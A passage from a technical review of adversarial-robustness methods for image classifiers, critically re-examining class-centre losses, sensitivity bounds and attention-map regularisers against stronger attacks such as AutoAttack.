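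|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cross-entropy | 92.9% | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| None | MMC, random centres | 92.3% | 29.2% | 18.4% |
| None | MMC, equally spaced centres | 92.7% | 36.0% | 24.8% |
| Targeted | Cross-entropy | 83.7% | 49.7% | 47.8% |
| Targeted | MMC | 83.0% | 54.8% | 53.5% |
| Untargeted | Cross-entropy | 80.9% | 55.4% | 53.9% |
| Untargeted | MMC | 81.8% | 56.3% | 55.0% |

The loss seemed to improve ordinary training by 21 points with almost no downside. It improved adversarial training by 5.7 points in one version and only 1.1 in the other.

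Pang and colleagues also ran the SPSA attack, which estimates gradients from samples. Accuracy was 57% with 128 samples per estimate, 41% with 4,096 and 37% with 8,192. They treated this fall towards the ten-step PGD result as evidence against gradient masking. But accuracy was still falling at the largest sample size, and 50-step PGD had already reduced it to below 25%.

Some of their other figures were warning signs. An attacker who accepts any wrong label should do at least as well as one who insists on a particular label. Yet at a budget of 16/255, the MMC network without adversarial training kept 17.5% accuracy under the untargeted attack and 13.4% under the targeted one. With targeted adversarial training, doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered the cross-entropy network's accuracy by 31.8 percentage points but the MMC network's by only 8.4. Either the MMC network was exceptionally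 robust to large changes, or the attack had trouble finding changes that would fool it.

The results were more modest from the start under the C&W attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The average size of that change, measured as straight-line distance, was 0.07 for the ordinary network, 0.17 for the MMC network and more than 0.6 for networks adversarially trained with cross-entropy.

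### Why distance alone is not enough

The distance between classes matters only in relation to how far an attack can move the features. Suppose that changing every pixel by at most ε can move the features by at most K × ε. The smallest K for which this holds everywhere is called the Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor, and it measures how sensitive the features are to the pixels. If d is the distance from an image's features to the decision boundary, no permitted perturbation can change the label as long as

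K · ε < d

At a budget of 8/255, an image at its own MMC centre, with d = 7.45, is safe if K is below about 237. With K = 200, the features can move by at most 6.3 and cannot reach the boundary. With K = 300, they might move by as much as 9.4, so the image is no longer guaranteed to be safe. It may still be safe, because K describes the worst case over all images and directions.

Multiplying every feature and every centre by ten increases the distance to the boundary to 74.5 but doesn't make the classifier any safer. The same change to the pixels now moves the features ten times as far, so K rises from 300 to 3,000 and the features can move by up to 94. Every image, clean or attacked, keeps its old label, and the attacker needs the same perturbation as before.

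This useless change lowers the prototype conformity loss. In the example with three classes, multiplying all the distances by ten takes the loss from −9.5 to −95. Nothing in the formula limits this scaling, although other parts of training, such as penalties on large weights, may do so in practice.

Fixed centres prevent rescaling, but they do not limit K. A network could place every clean training image exactly on its centre, reducing the MMC loss to zero, and still have features that change sharply a short distance from each image. The spacing of the centres does not make such sharp changes unavoidable. If a photograph of a cat and one of a dog differ by at most 0.5 in any pixel value, moving between centres 14.9 apart requires a K of at least 30, far below the limit of 237. A robust network with these centres could therefore exist, but a loss on clean images does not steer training towards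 it.

Mustafa and colleagues stated the same condition in one of their propositions: a network is robust if the margin between classes is more than twice λ, where λ measures how far a permitted perturbation can move an image's features. Their loss increases the margin but has no term that reduces λ. Adversarial training limits this movement, at least near the training images, because it raises the loss whenever an attack moves the features far enough to hurt the classification. This is a reason to expect the versions with adversarial training to survive stronger attacks better than those without it.

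### What stronger attacks found

Tramèr and colleagues chose the MMC loss as their example of defences that replace cross-entropy. They suspected that training with a different loss would produce a loss surface on which the usual cross-entropy attack works badly, so they looked at the logits, which this network computes from the distances to the centres. The largest logit was usually near 0 and the rest near −200, because the squared distance between any two of the fixed centres is 222. Gaps this large make the gradient of the cross-entropy vanish.

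Dividing the logits by a large constant cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 24% to 18%, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that they needed a loss closer to what the classifier does. They dropped the softmax. For each wrong class in turn, they minimised

‖g(x′) − μ_i‖²

where g(x′) stands for the features of the attacked image and μ_i for the centre of the wrong class. This moves the features straight towards a known point. At a budget of 0.031, accuracy fell below 0.5%. The starting figure of 24% matches the network that Pang and colleagues trained without adversarial training.

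Tramèr and colleagues wrote that the original evaluation had included no adaptive attack. The published paper does report one, and its targeted form minimises the same distance to a wrong class's centre as their attack does, but it left 26.6% accuracy after 50 steps. Their attack was likely more successful partly because it tried every wrong class and needed only one success, whereas an attack that tries one wrong class per image may pick a hard one.

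Tramèr and colleagues contacted the researchers behind all thirteen defences in their study before publishing. All but one group acknowledged that the attacks worked. The other had not answered, and Tramèr and colleagues do not name it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on both kinds of centre loss, including an adversarially trained MMC network. The budget is 8/255.

| Network | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Square | AutoAttack |
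|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype conformity | 32.3% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 33.9% | 0.3% |
| MMC, no adversarial training | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| MMC with adversarial training | 55.0% | 57.1% | 43.5% | 49.7% | 43.5% |

The two losses failed in different ways. For the prototype conformity network, a better search on the ordinary cross-entropy removed about three quarters of the reported accuracy, which suggests that the original attack's steps were too short. For the MMC network without adversarial training, the same search had almost no effect because the gradient had vanished, but switching the attack's loss to DLR brought accuracy to zero. DLR does not use the class centres, so an attacker did not need to know how the defence worked.

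It is unclear which version of the prototype conformity network this was, because its clean accuracy of 89.2% and reported accuracy of 32.3% match none of the versions in the original CIFAR-10 results. The drop to 0.3% would be surprising for a network with sound adversarial training, although a network trained against a weak attack can fail under a strong one. Either way, the result leaves little reason to trust the reported 46.7% until someone tests that version with stronger attacks.

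The adversarially trained MMC network kept 43.5%, so it is somewhat robust. Mądry and colleagues' network, which uses no centre loss, kept 44.0% in the same tests, but it is much larger, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the loss.

A better comparison would be the cross-entropy network that Pang and colleagues trained in the same way, which scored 53.9% under their PGD attack. Croce and Hein did not test it, but most of the networks in their study that used plain adversarial training scored about three to five points lower under AutoAttack than in their published results. A five-point drop would have left this network with about 49%. The MMC network's published score was 1.1 points higher than the cross-entropy network's, but it fell by 11.5 points under AutoAttack, to 43.5%. The fixed centres may therefore have made adversarial training worse.

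Masking also persisted in this version. Accuracy was 49.7% under Square Attack, which is black-box, and 57.1% under the white-box attack on cross-entropy, although a white-box attack normally lowers accuracy more. Adversarial training had restored some real robustness but had not removed the unusual logits that the loss produces.

### Equal angles between classes

If scale gives no protection, a designer can ignore it and work with angles. Xu, Li and Yang (2020), in *Improve Adversarial Robustness via Weight Penalization on Classification Layer*, start from the final layer, where each class has a weight vector and its logit is the dot product of that vector and the features. To change the label, an attacker has to rotate the features from one class's region into another's, and lengthening the features does not increase the rotation required.

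They prove that, when all k weight vectors have the same length s, the smallest angle between them is largest if and only if every pair satisfies

w_i · w_j = −s² / (k − 1)

This is the same arrangement as the MMC centres. Xu and colleagues do not fix it in advance. They add a penalty to the cross-entropy, which leaves the network some freedom:

CE + α · ‖WWᵀ − Σ‖

The rows of W are the weight vectors, so WWᵀ contains the dot product of each vector with itself and with every other vector. Σ contains the values these products would have if the vectors were equally spaced. With ten classes and the paper's setting of s = 0.1, the target is 0.01 for the product of a vector with itself and −0.0011 for the product of two different vectors.

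The gain in angle is small when there are many classes. If an image's features lie in the middle of its region, the attacker has to turn them by about half the angle between two weight vectors. This is 45° when the vectors are at right angles, 48.2° for ten equally spaced classes, and 45.3° for 100 equally spaced classes. With 100 classes, the optimum is therefore almost the same as right angles. The penalty does not address sensitivity, which again determines how many degrees a small change to the pixels can turn the features.

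Xu and colleagues also noticed a problem with fixed centres. Many networks end in a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so their features can never be negative. Three equally spaced centres in a plane include at least one that such features cannot get near. Pang and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 92.7%, which suggests that the problem did little harm in their networks. Xu and colleagues nevertheless replaced the ReLU with tanh, which keeps every feature between −1 and 1. This limit also stops the network from lowering its cross-entropy by making the feature vectors longer and longer.

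They reported 94.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 78.4% under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, without adversarial training. That would be remarkable, since the most robust network in Bunzel's 2026 comparison keeps 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. The 78.4% is high for a penalty on one layer, and the attack targeted only cross-entropy, so the result needs a stronger test before anyone accepts it.

One specific reason for doubt is that tanh flattens out for large inputs. At an input of 10, it differs from 1 by about 4 × 10⁻⁹, which single precision rounds away. Software that computes the slope as 1 − tanh² then gets exactly zero, so PGD gets no gradient through that feature. Whether this happened depends on how large the inputs to the tanh became. An attack that targets the values before the tanh could settle the question.

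### Limiting sensitivity

Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, put separation and sensitivity into one formula. Let Φ(x) be the features of image x, and let Δ be the size of the smallest change that gives it a wrong label, measured as straight-line distance. They prove that

Δ ≥ θ · ‖Φ(x)‖ / max ‖∇Φ‖

Here θ is the cosine of the angle between the features and the direction that separates the two classes in the final layer. Multiplying θ by the length of the features gives their distance from the decision boundary. The denominator is the fastest rate at which the features change anywhere within a chosen distance of the image. If the features are 6 units from the boundary and never change faster than 12 units per unit of pixel distance, an attacker has to change the image by at least 0.5. Multiplying all the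 features by ten multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by ten, so the bound stays at 0.5.

Yang and colleagues chose to reduce the denominator. Computing it exactly would be too slow, so they use the largest singular value σ of each layer's weights, which is the most that the layer can stretch any input. If the functions between layers never have a slope above 1, the whole feature extractor can stretch an input by at most the product of these values. Three layers with a largest singular value of 5 can stretch a change by up to 125 times, and reducing each value to 3 lowers the limit to 27. The penalty is the sum of the squares, which is cheaper to use in training than the product:

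(γ/2) · Σ σ²(layer), over every layer except the last

Leaving out the last layer matters because the penalty is meant to act on the features. On a toy problem with two input values, an older version of the penalty that covered all the layers mostly shrank the final weights and hardly moved the decision boundary. The new version widened the margin around the training points.

On MNIST, Yang and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units and attacked 1,000 test images. The penalty increased the average distance to the nearest adversarial input by more than the older version did, but slightly reduced clean accuracy. When they replaced the final layer with a new one fitted to the same features, the network was again more robust than without the penalty, and clean accuracy did not fall.

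The distances come from a black-box attack that searches for the closest image with a different label. A white-box attack might find closer images, so these distances are upper bounds. The network is also much smaller than those in the other experiments. The results support the argument about sensitivity, but they do not show how the penalty would compare with adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

### Centres and projections in newer adversarial training

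More recent methods add class geometry to adversarial training from the start. *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2025) proposes Adv-DPNP, which uses one set of vectors as both the class centres and the weights of the final layer. In earlier designs these were separate, so the decision boundaries could be inconsistent with the class centres. The vectors lie on a sphere of fixed radius, so the network cannot separate them by making them longer. An older method in the same family, AT-HE, normalises both the features and the class weights during adversarial training and adds a margin between their angles.

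For clean images, part of the Adv-DPNP loss is

CE + (λ/2) · ‖f − c_y‖²

where c_y is the centre of the correct class. Another term pushes each centre away from its nearest rival, which Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues call its negative prototype. For cats, this would probably be the dog centre. A third term keeps the output probabilities for clean and attacked images close together, much as TRADES does. The loss therefore acts on both separation and sensitivity.

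The feature extractor trains on attacked images, but the class centres depend only on clean ones. If an attack moves a cat image's features in among those of dogs, using that image to update the cat centre could pull the centre towards the dogs. Because the centre stays put, training on the image instead moves its features back towards the cat centre. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues argue that earlier prototype methods lost robustness because they let attacked images move the centres.

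On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the paper reports higher clean accuracy than leading adversarial training methods. It describes the robustness as "competitive" in the abstract but claims consistent improvements in both clean and robust accuracy in the introduction. The more cautious wording suggests that the main benefit is on clean images. Comparing the full method with plain adversarial training also cannot separate the effect of the centres from that of the consistency term, which is known to help by itself.

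*Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2025) compares individual images rather than using class centres. For each attacked image, the method finds the closest image of another class in the network's representation and tries to remove what the two have in common before computing the loss. It does the same for the clean image.

Singh and colleagues draw their motivation from an MNIST network trained on FGSM inputs. They picked ten digits and retrieved the ten nearest neighbours of each from other classes. Almost all the neighbours of a given digit came from a single class, so a 5, for instance, had mostly 8s as neighbours. They took this as a sign that adversarial training leaves the classes entangled. But they had searched only among other classes, so the result shows which other class is nearest and doesn't show that it is too close.

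The correction they give is

z̃ = z − λ · (z · z_n / ‖z‖²) · z

where z is the image's own vector, z_n is the neighbour's and λ sets the strength. In their theoretical analysis these vectors are logits. To remove the neighbour's direction from z, the formula would have to subtract a multiple of z_n. As written, it subtracts a multiple of z itself, which only rescales the logits.

If the cat photograph has logits (2, 1, −1), a neighbouring dog has logits (1, 2, −1), and λ is 0.5, then z · z_n is 5 and ‖z‖² is 6. The formula therefore multiplies the cat's logits by 1 − 5/12, or about 0.58. They become (1.17, 0.58, −0.58), and the gap between cat and dog shrinks from 1 to 0.58. Subtracting 5/12 of the dog's logits instead would have given (1.58, 0.17, −0.58) and widened the gap to 1.42.

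The rescaling could still help. It raises the cross-entropy on the cat from 0.35 to 0.55, so training keeps working on an image that has a close neighbour in another class. This would give difficult images more weight, which is a different mechanism from the one the method is named after.

Singh and colleagues also prove that the correction lowers the Lipschitz constant of the final layer, which they give as a reason for greater robustness. But multiplying the logits by 0.58 reduces their sensitivity and the gaps between them by the same factor, so the attacker needs the same perturbation as before. If z · z_n is negative, the correction enlarges the logits instead.

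They report consistent gains in robust accuracy over adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and results competitive with leading methods on SVHN and Tiny ImageNet. The proof does not explain those gains. A simple control would shrink the logits of every training image by the same average factor, without looking for neighbours, to see how much of the improvement remains.

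## Does keeping the attention map steady under attack help?

Attention-map losses act on earlier layers that still record where in the image a pattern was, whereas losses built on class centres usually act on a network's final features, which have lost that information. Several research groups noticed that when an attack fools a classifier, the regions that drive its prediction often move from the object to the background, so they added a term to adversarial training that penalises this movement. Among the image classifiers below, only one version has AutoAttack results, and it gained 2.3 points over plain adversarial training. The larger gains reported elsewhere were measured against weaker attacks.

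### Two ways to compute the map

A channel is one of the small grids that make up a late convolutional layer. Suppose a layer has two channels, each a 2 × 2 grid, and the photograph shows a cat above a strip of grass. The first channel responds to fur and the second to grass.

| Position | Fur channel | Grass channel | Pooled map | Grad-CAM map for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
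| Top right | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

The pooled map averages the absolute values of the channels at each position. It shows where the layer is active, but gives activity on the grass the same weight as activity on the fur.

Grad-CAM, a widely used method for explaining a classifier's output, weights each channel by its effect on one class:

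map = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ ), where αₖ is the average over all positions of ∂y/∂Aₖ

Aₖ is channel k and y is the logit of the chosen class. Suppose the final layer averages each channel over its four positions, then computes the cat logit as twice the fur average minus twice the grass average. The averages are 3.5 and 2, so the logit is 3. Raising a single fur value by 1 raises the fur average by 0.25 and the logit by 0.5, so α is 0.5 for fur and, by the same calculation, −0.5 for grass. The weighted sum is 4 and 3 in the top row and −1 and −3 in the bottom row. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves only the fur.

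Grad-CAM maps are specific to a class, and the training losses below use the correct class. It also takes more compute in training than a pooled map, which needs only the activations. Grad-CAM's weights are gradients, so training on a loss over the map requires differentiating those gradients.

### Penalising the distance between maps

Goodman, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Attention and Adversarial Logit Pairing*, scale both maps to length 1 before comparing them:

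M(x, x′) = Σ over layers of ‖ Q(x′)/‖Q(x′)‖ − Q(x)/‖Q(x)‖ ‖

Q(x) is the map for image x, written out as a list. If an attack changes the cat map from (4, 3, 0, 0) to (0, 3, 0, 4), both lists have a Euclidean length of 5. Dividing each by its length gives (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8), which are 1.13 apart. The largest possible distance between two scaled maps without negative values is 1.41, which occurs when they do not overlap. Because of the scaling, a network cannot lower this loss by shrinking its activations.

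Other versions leave out the scaling. Li, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Feature Matching*, penalise the squared distance between unscaled class activation maps, because they believe rescaling interferes with the matching. They also penalise the size of both maps. A network can lower this loss by shrinking its maps, just as it can lower the adversarial logit pairing (ALP) loss by shrinking its logits, and the size penalty makes this weakness worse.

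They combined the term with ALP and tested on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Their network kept 52.95% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 46.28% for ALP alone and 45.87% for adversarial training. They used only the first 1,000 test images, but the gain of 6.7 points over ALP alone is about 67 images, which is too many to attribute to chance. They also report 51.54% accuracy under a 30-step C&W attack, but no AutoAttack result.

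### Rectification and preservation

Wu, Sang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Activation Rectification and Preservation*, first measured how far attention maps move under attack. They took the 38,245 ImageNet validation images that an ordinary InceptionV3 network classified correctly and attacked each with a single step towards its least likely class. The attack fooled the network on 74.1% of the images.

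Grad-CAM gave an 8 × 8 map for each image. Wu and colleagues kept the highest-valued cells in each map, then divided the number kept in both the clean and attacked maps by the number kept in either.

| Cells kept | Overlap when the attack succeeded | Overlap when it failed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 57% |
| 10 | 49% | 68% |
| 20 | 61% | 77% |
| 30 | 68% | 81% |

Successful attacks clearly moved the map further, but the difference is smaller than one would expect from the example pictures in such papers. An overlap of 39% corresponds to about 2.8 shared cells out of five, and 57% to about 3.6. A typical successful attack therefore left more than half of the strongest cells where they were.

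Wu and colleagues also compared the clean maps with boxes drawn around the objects. The overlap was below 50% on 5,857 images, and the attack fooled the network on 82.8% of these. They concluded that a classifier is easier to fool when its map misses part of the object, and designed one loss term for each finding.

The preservation term is the distance between the clean and attacked Grad-CAM maps, using the sum of absolute differences. The rectification term is meant to make the map cover everything the prediction depends on. It hides every part of the image where the map is above its own average, then rewards the network if its output changes a lot:

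L_r = −( ‖f(x) − f(x_m)‖ + ‖f(x′) − f(x′_m)‖ )

Here f gives the network's output and x_m is the image with those parts hidden. In the example, the map's average is 1.75, so the top half is hidden and only grass is left. If the network still outputs "cat", it was relying on something outside its map, and the loss stays high. The term doesn't use the cat's true position, so if the map covered the grass instead, the term would reward the network for depending on grass.

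The next table gives accuracy with and without the two terms, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on ImageNet.

| Dataset and training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | C&W, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 83.4% | 44.7% | 35.8% |
| The same with both terms | 83.6% | 48.5% | 39.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ALP | 82.8% | 48.6% | 40.0% |
| The same with both terms | 80.5% | 52.0% | 42.3% |
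| ImageNet, adversarial training | 55.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| The same with both terms | 46.5% | 1.3% | 18.1% |
| ImageNet, ALP | 50.7% | 9.9% | 3.9% |
| The same with both terms | 47.1% | 12.6% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10, adding the two terms to adversarial training raised accuracy by 3.8 points under both attacks. ALP, which uses no attention map, raised it slightly more. Adding the attention terms to ALP raised accuracy by a further 2.3 points under C&W, the stronger of the two attacks, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points.

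The large gains on ImageNet under C&W are misleading. With both terms and ALP, the network kept 31.4% accuracy under C&W but only 12.6% under PGD, and an attacker would choose PGD. Accuracy under PGD was still falling, from 17.6% after 40 steps to 12.6% after 100, so more steps would probably lower it further. The ImageNet results also fail the standard check that PGD should reduce accuracy more than single-step FGSM does. The ALP network kept 23.7% under ten steps of PGD but only 9.9% under FGSM, so the PGD settings were poorly suited to this network. Wu and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on any dataset.

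The attention and distance terms helped least on MNIST, where they added half a point to adversarial training under 100 steps of PGD. A handwritten digit fills most of its image, so the attention map has little background to move to.

### Copying the map from a clean network

If both maps can change during training, a network can make them agree by moving the clean map to a worse place. *Adversarial Robustness via Attention Transfer*, by Li, Feng and colleagues, prevents this by taking the target map from a second network, the teacher, which has trained on clean images only and no longer changes. The student starts as a copy of the teacher and goes through adversarial training with the added loss

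‖T(x) − S(x′)‖ + ‖T(x) − S(x)‖

T and S are the Grad-CAM maps of the teacher and the student, taken from the last convolutional layer. The first distance keeps the attention map steady for the attacked image, and the second does so for the clean image. The full loss also includes a logit pairing term.

The results on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, were far ahead of anything else at the time.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
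|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.25% | 56.22% | 49.70% | 45.87% |
| ALP | 86.52% | 60.57% | 52.32% | 46.28% |
| Triplet loss (TLA) | 86.21% | 58.88% | 53.87% | 51.59% |
| Attention transfer | 91.89% | 76.74% | 70.15% | 63.81% |

The paper reports no AutoAttack result and no black-box attack, and the 63.81% is doubtful for several reasons. Going from seven PGD steps to 20 lowered the network's accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 3.8 for adversarial training, so the short attack worked unusually badly on this network. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy fell much further, from 62.65% under FGSM to 28.84% under a 20-step version of it, while accuracy with adversarial training fell from 29.24% to 24.03%. Under 20 steps of PGD, the network's lead over ALP on CIFAR-100 was only 2.1 points.

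The size of the claim also matters, because the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel compared in 2026 average 53.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, even though many of them used extra training images or much more computation. A 2019 network by Zhang and Xu with a similar profile had a reported accuracy of 68.7%, which fell to 36.5% under AutoAttack.

To argue against gradient masking, Li and colleagues plotted the loss around two test images and found that the surface was flat. This is evidence against a bumpy surface, but vanishing gradients would also make the surface flat. They acknowledge that the defence still needs a formal analysis and list gradient-free attacks as future work. It is also unclear how much of the result comes from the attention loss, because their comparison of the separate terms shows attention maps for an example image but gives no accuracies.

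### Reading the AT+ALP results

Goodman and colleagues call their method AT+ALP, for attention and adversarial logit pairing. The loss is

CE + α · ALP + β · M

with M as defined above. They tested it on three small sets of photographs: 17 kinds of flower, four ImageNet classes (tench, goldfish, white shark and dog), and dogs versus cats. The budgets were 0.25 and 0.5, which are 8 and 16 times the usual 8/255, and PGD ran for 200 steps. They describe this as a "highly challenging" attack that no one had tried on such a range of datasets.

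All the attacks are transferred from another network. In the gray-box test, the attacker makes the adversarial images on a ResNet-101, the same design as the defended network, and in the black-box test, on a larger ResNet-152. The gray-box images apparently come from the undefended ResNet-101, since that network classifies at most 3% of them correctly.

A budget of 0.5 also lets the attacker turn every photograph into the same grey square, which reduces any classifier to chance. If the classes are equally common, accuracy cannot exceed 1/17 on the flowers, 1/4 on the four ImageNet classes and 1/2 on the dogs and cats. Neither version of the paper includes this calculation. The next table shows these limits beside the reported accuracies at this budget.

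| Dataset | Limit from the grey image | Adversarial training, gray-box | AT+ALP, gray-box | AT+ALP, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 flowers | 5.9% | 34% | 50% | 51% |
| Four ImageNet classes | 25% | 76% | 82% | 82% |
| Dogs vs. cats | 50% | 51% | 67% | 71% |

Every AT+ALP figure is above the limit, so none can be close to the network's true robust accuracy at that budget. The grey image also needs no knowledge of the network, so even the black-box attacker in the paper could use it. The figures measure resistance to PGD images made on another network, which is common. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 86.0% accuracy on attacks transferred from a network trained on clean images, but 45.8% under white-box PGD.

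The grey-image limit does not apply at a budget of 0.25, but the results there have another problem. AT+ALP scored 82% on the four ImageNet classes at both budgets. Doubling the budget should make an attack stronger, so the unchanged score means the attack did not use the extra budget.

The comparison with other methods is also weaker than it looks. The ImageNet test set has 200 images, so the six-point lead over adversarial training is only 12 images. On dogs and cats, the 16-point lead is over an adversarial training score of 51%, which is no better than guessing. On the flowers, at a budget of 0.25, adversarial training scored 55%. Adding only the attention term lowered this to 41%, and adding only ALP lowered it to 47%, but adding both raised it to 68%. Goodman and colleagues do not explain this reversal.

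A journal version three years later added a much better experiment. Li, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Attention and Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them white-box at 8/255. The tests also included AutoAttack and RayS, a black-box attack that uses only the predicted label. The figures are averages over three runs.

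| Training | Clean | PGD, 7 steps | AutoAttack | RayS | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.2% | 51.6% | 46.1% | 57.3% | 2.6 hours |
| ALP | 82.7% | 52.7% | 46.8% | 59.4% | 2.6 hours |
| Attention term | 83.5% | 53.0% | 48.4% | 59.2% | 2.6 hours |
| TRADES | 82.1% | 54.6% | 49.0% | 58.9% | 3.7 hours |

Adding the attention term to adversarial training raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.3 points without reducing clean accuracy or measurably increasing training time. The gain was larger under AutoAttack than under PGD, which is the opposite of what gradient masking usually produces. TRADES was 0.6 points more robust but less accurate on clean images and about 40% slower to train. The paper doesn't report variation between runs, so the exact size of these differences is uncertain.

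The table has no row for AT+ALP, the combination in the paper's title, so it is unknown whether AT+ALP beats the attention term alone under a white-box attack. The journal version of *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Attention and Adversarial Logit Pairing* includes plots of the loss near test images, in which ALP alone and the attention term alone sometimes make the surface bumpier. The surface appears smoother with the combination, but a few plots cannot replace an AutoAttack result.

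### Maps guided by text

OpenAI's CLIP classifies images without training on the specific classes. One network turns the image into a vector, another does the same for a phrase describing each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and CLIP predicts the class whose phrase vector is most similar to the image vector. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2024) reports that 100 steps of PGD reduced CLIP's average accuracy on 16 datasets to 4.9%.

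The phrase gives a direct way to compute an attention map. Just before CLIP's image network combines its features into one vector, it has a separate vector for each region of the image. Yu and colleagues multiply each of these by the vector for the correct phrase:

A(x) = F(x) · g(t)ᵀ

F(x) contains the region vectors and g(t) is the phrase vector. A region that matches "cat" gets a high value. Compared with the clean images, the high values in the attacked images had moved to other objects or to the background, or had disappeared.

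Their method, TGA-ZSR, resembles attention transfer. The original CLIP is the fixed teacher, and a copy undergoes adversarial training on Tiny ImageNet with the loss

CE + α · ‖A_new(x′) − A_orig(x)‖ + β · ‖A_new(x) − A_orig(x)‖

Training on one dataset can damage CLIP's ability to classify others. The β term is also meant to limit that damage here, by keeping the clean maps close to the originals. An earlier method, PMG-AFT, instead kept the attacked image's features close to those of the original model.

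Yu and colleagues report a 9.58% improvement in robust accuracy over the best earlier method, averaged over the 16 datasets. Their main comparison uses PGD, which gave inflated results for several of the methods described above, so this figure may also be too high. The loss also uses only the map for the correct phrase, so an attack that leaves the "cat" map unchanged but makes the image more similar to "a photo of a dog" can change the label without raising either map term.

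*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) argues that earlier defences for CLIP neglected the role of text, and replaces class labels with detailed captions during adversarial training. It reports that captions describing an object's properties as well as naming it make the model more robust on new datasets.

### Does the shifted map cause the error?

Attention losses make the most sense if attacks succeed by moving the attention map. Li and colleagues, in the attention-transfer paper, say that their examples suggest "a causal link". In one example, the map moved a long way and the label changed from "lorikeet" to "black swan", while in another the map barely moved and the label remained "mastiff". Wu and colleagues found the same association across thousands of images. But a perturbation that greatly disturbs a network's features will tend to change both the map and the label, so the association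 would appear even if the map had no effect on the prediction.

The attention map is only a summary of the features. The network does not use the map to classify images, and nothing checks at test time whether it has moved. A better question is whether the map and the label can change separately.

A map can move without an error. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, search for perturbations that do exactly this. Their attack maximises

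‖ e(x)/‖e(x)‖ − e(x′)/‖e(x′)‖ ‖ − γ · ‖l(x) − l(x′)‖

where e is the map and l contains the logarithms of the class probabilities. The first part is the same scaled distance that Goodman and colleagues penalise. The second part penalises the attacker for changing the output. For an ordinary ResNet-50 and maps made from pixel gradients, the average score was 0.61, which corresponds to turning the map by about 36°. Adversarial training reduced it to 0.21, although it includes no attention term.

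The label can also change while the map stays still, as the fur and grass example shows. Suppose the dog logit is half the grass average, because most dogs in the training photographs stood on grass. The clean image then has logits of 3 for cat and 1 for dog. There are two simple ways to reverse this order without moving one of the maps:

- **Grad-CAM map.** An attack adds 4 to both grass values in the bottom row, which raises the grass average from 2 to 4. The cat logit falls to −1 and the dog logit rises to 2. The weighted sum in the bottom row becomes more negative, and the ReLU still turns it into zero, so the map for "cat" is the same as before.
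- **Pooled map.** An attack swaps the contents of the two channels. The average at each position does not change, so neither does the map. The cat logit becomes −3 and the dog logit 1.75.

In both cases the map-matching loss is zero and the classifier is wrong. The cross-entropy on the attacked image still penalises the error, which is why these terms need adversarial training. Experiments would be needed to show whether an attacker could produce such changes in a real network with tiny pixel changes. Wu and colleagues tried only the reverse, adding a term to the attack that pushes the map away from its original position. Against an undefended network at 4/255, this lowered accuracy under three steps of PGD from 13.6% to 10.8%. Moving the map helped a short attack a little, but more steps might have done the same without it.

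Other results also show that networks with steadier or better-placed attention maps are not always more robust. Goodman and colleagues measured how strongly their networks responded to the parts of each flower that identify it, using images attacked with a budget of 0.25. In the gray-box test, the network with only the attention term scored 0.56 on this measure and adversarial training scored 0.44, but adversarial training was 14 points more accurate. ALP had the lowest score, 0.15, but was still six points more accurate than the attention term alone. AT+ALP had both the highest score, 0.96, and the highest accuracy, so the measure is loosely related to robustness.

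*Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (Singh et al.) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10. It measures the overlap between the most important pixels before and after an attack on the map. The paper's best training method for steady maps scored 92.9 on this measure and reached 37.5% accuracy under attack. The training objective with the lowest accuracy under attack, 15.15%, scored 74.8. Steadier maps went together with greater robustness in this comparison, but 37.5% is low for a network whose maps barely change.

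In an extreme case, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced a trained ResNet-50's activation functions with smoother ones. Its maps became perfectly steady, with a score of 0.00, but its accuracy on clean images from ten classes fell to 10%, no better than guessing.

The evidence is consistent with the attention map shifting mostly because the attack disturbs the network's features. Penalising the shift can still help, because the network can reduce it by making its features less sensitive to the attack. That would explain a gain of about two points under AutoAttack. If so, the gain does not depend on the network using the right part of the picture, and a loss term on the features might work just as well. Li and colleagues' 2020 paper compared its map loss with matching features directly, but only by plotting the loss around two images.

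### Attention inside transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses a softmax to compute explicit attention weights that sum to 1. These weights determine how much each patch contributes to the next layer, so changing them can change the prediction directly.

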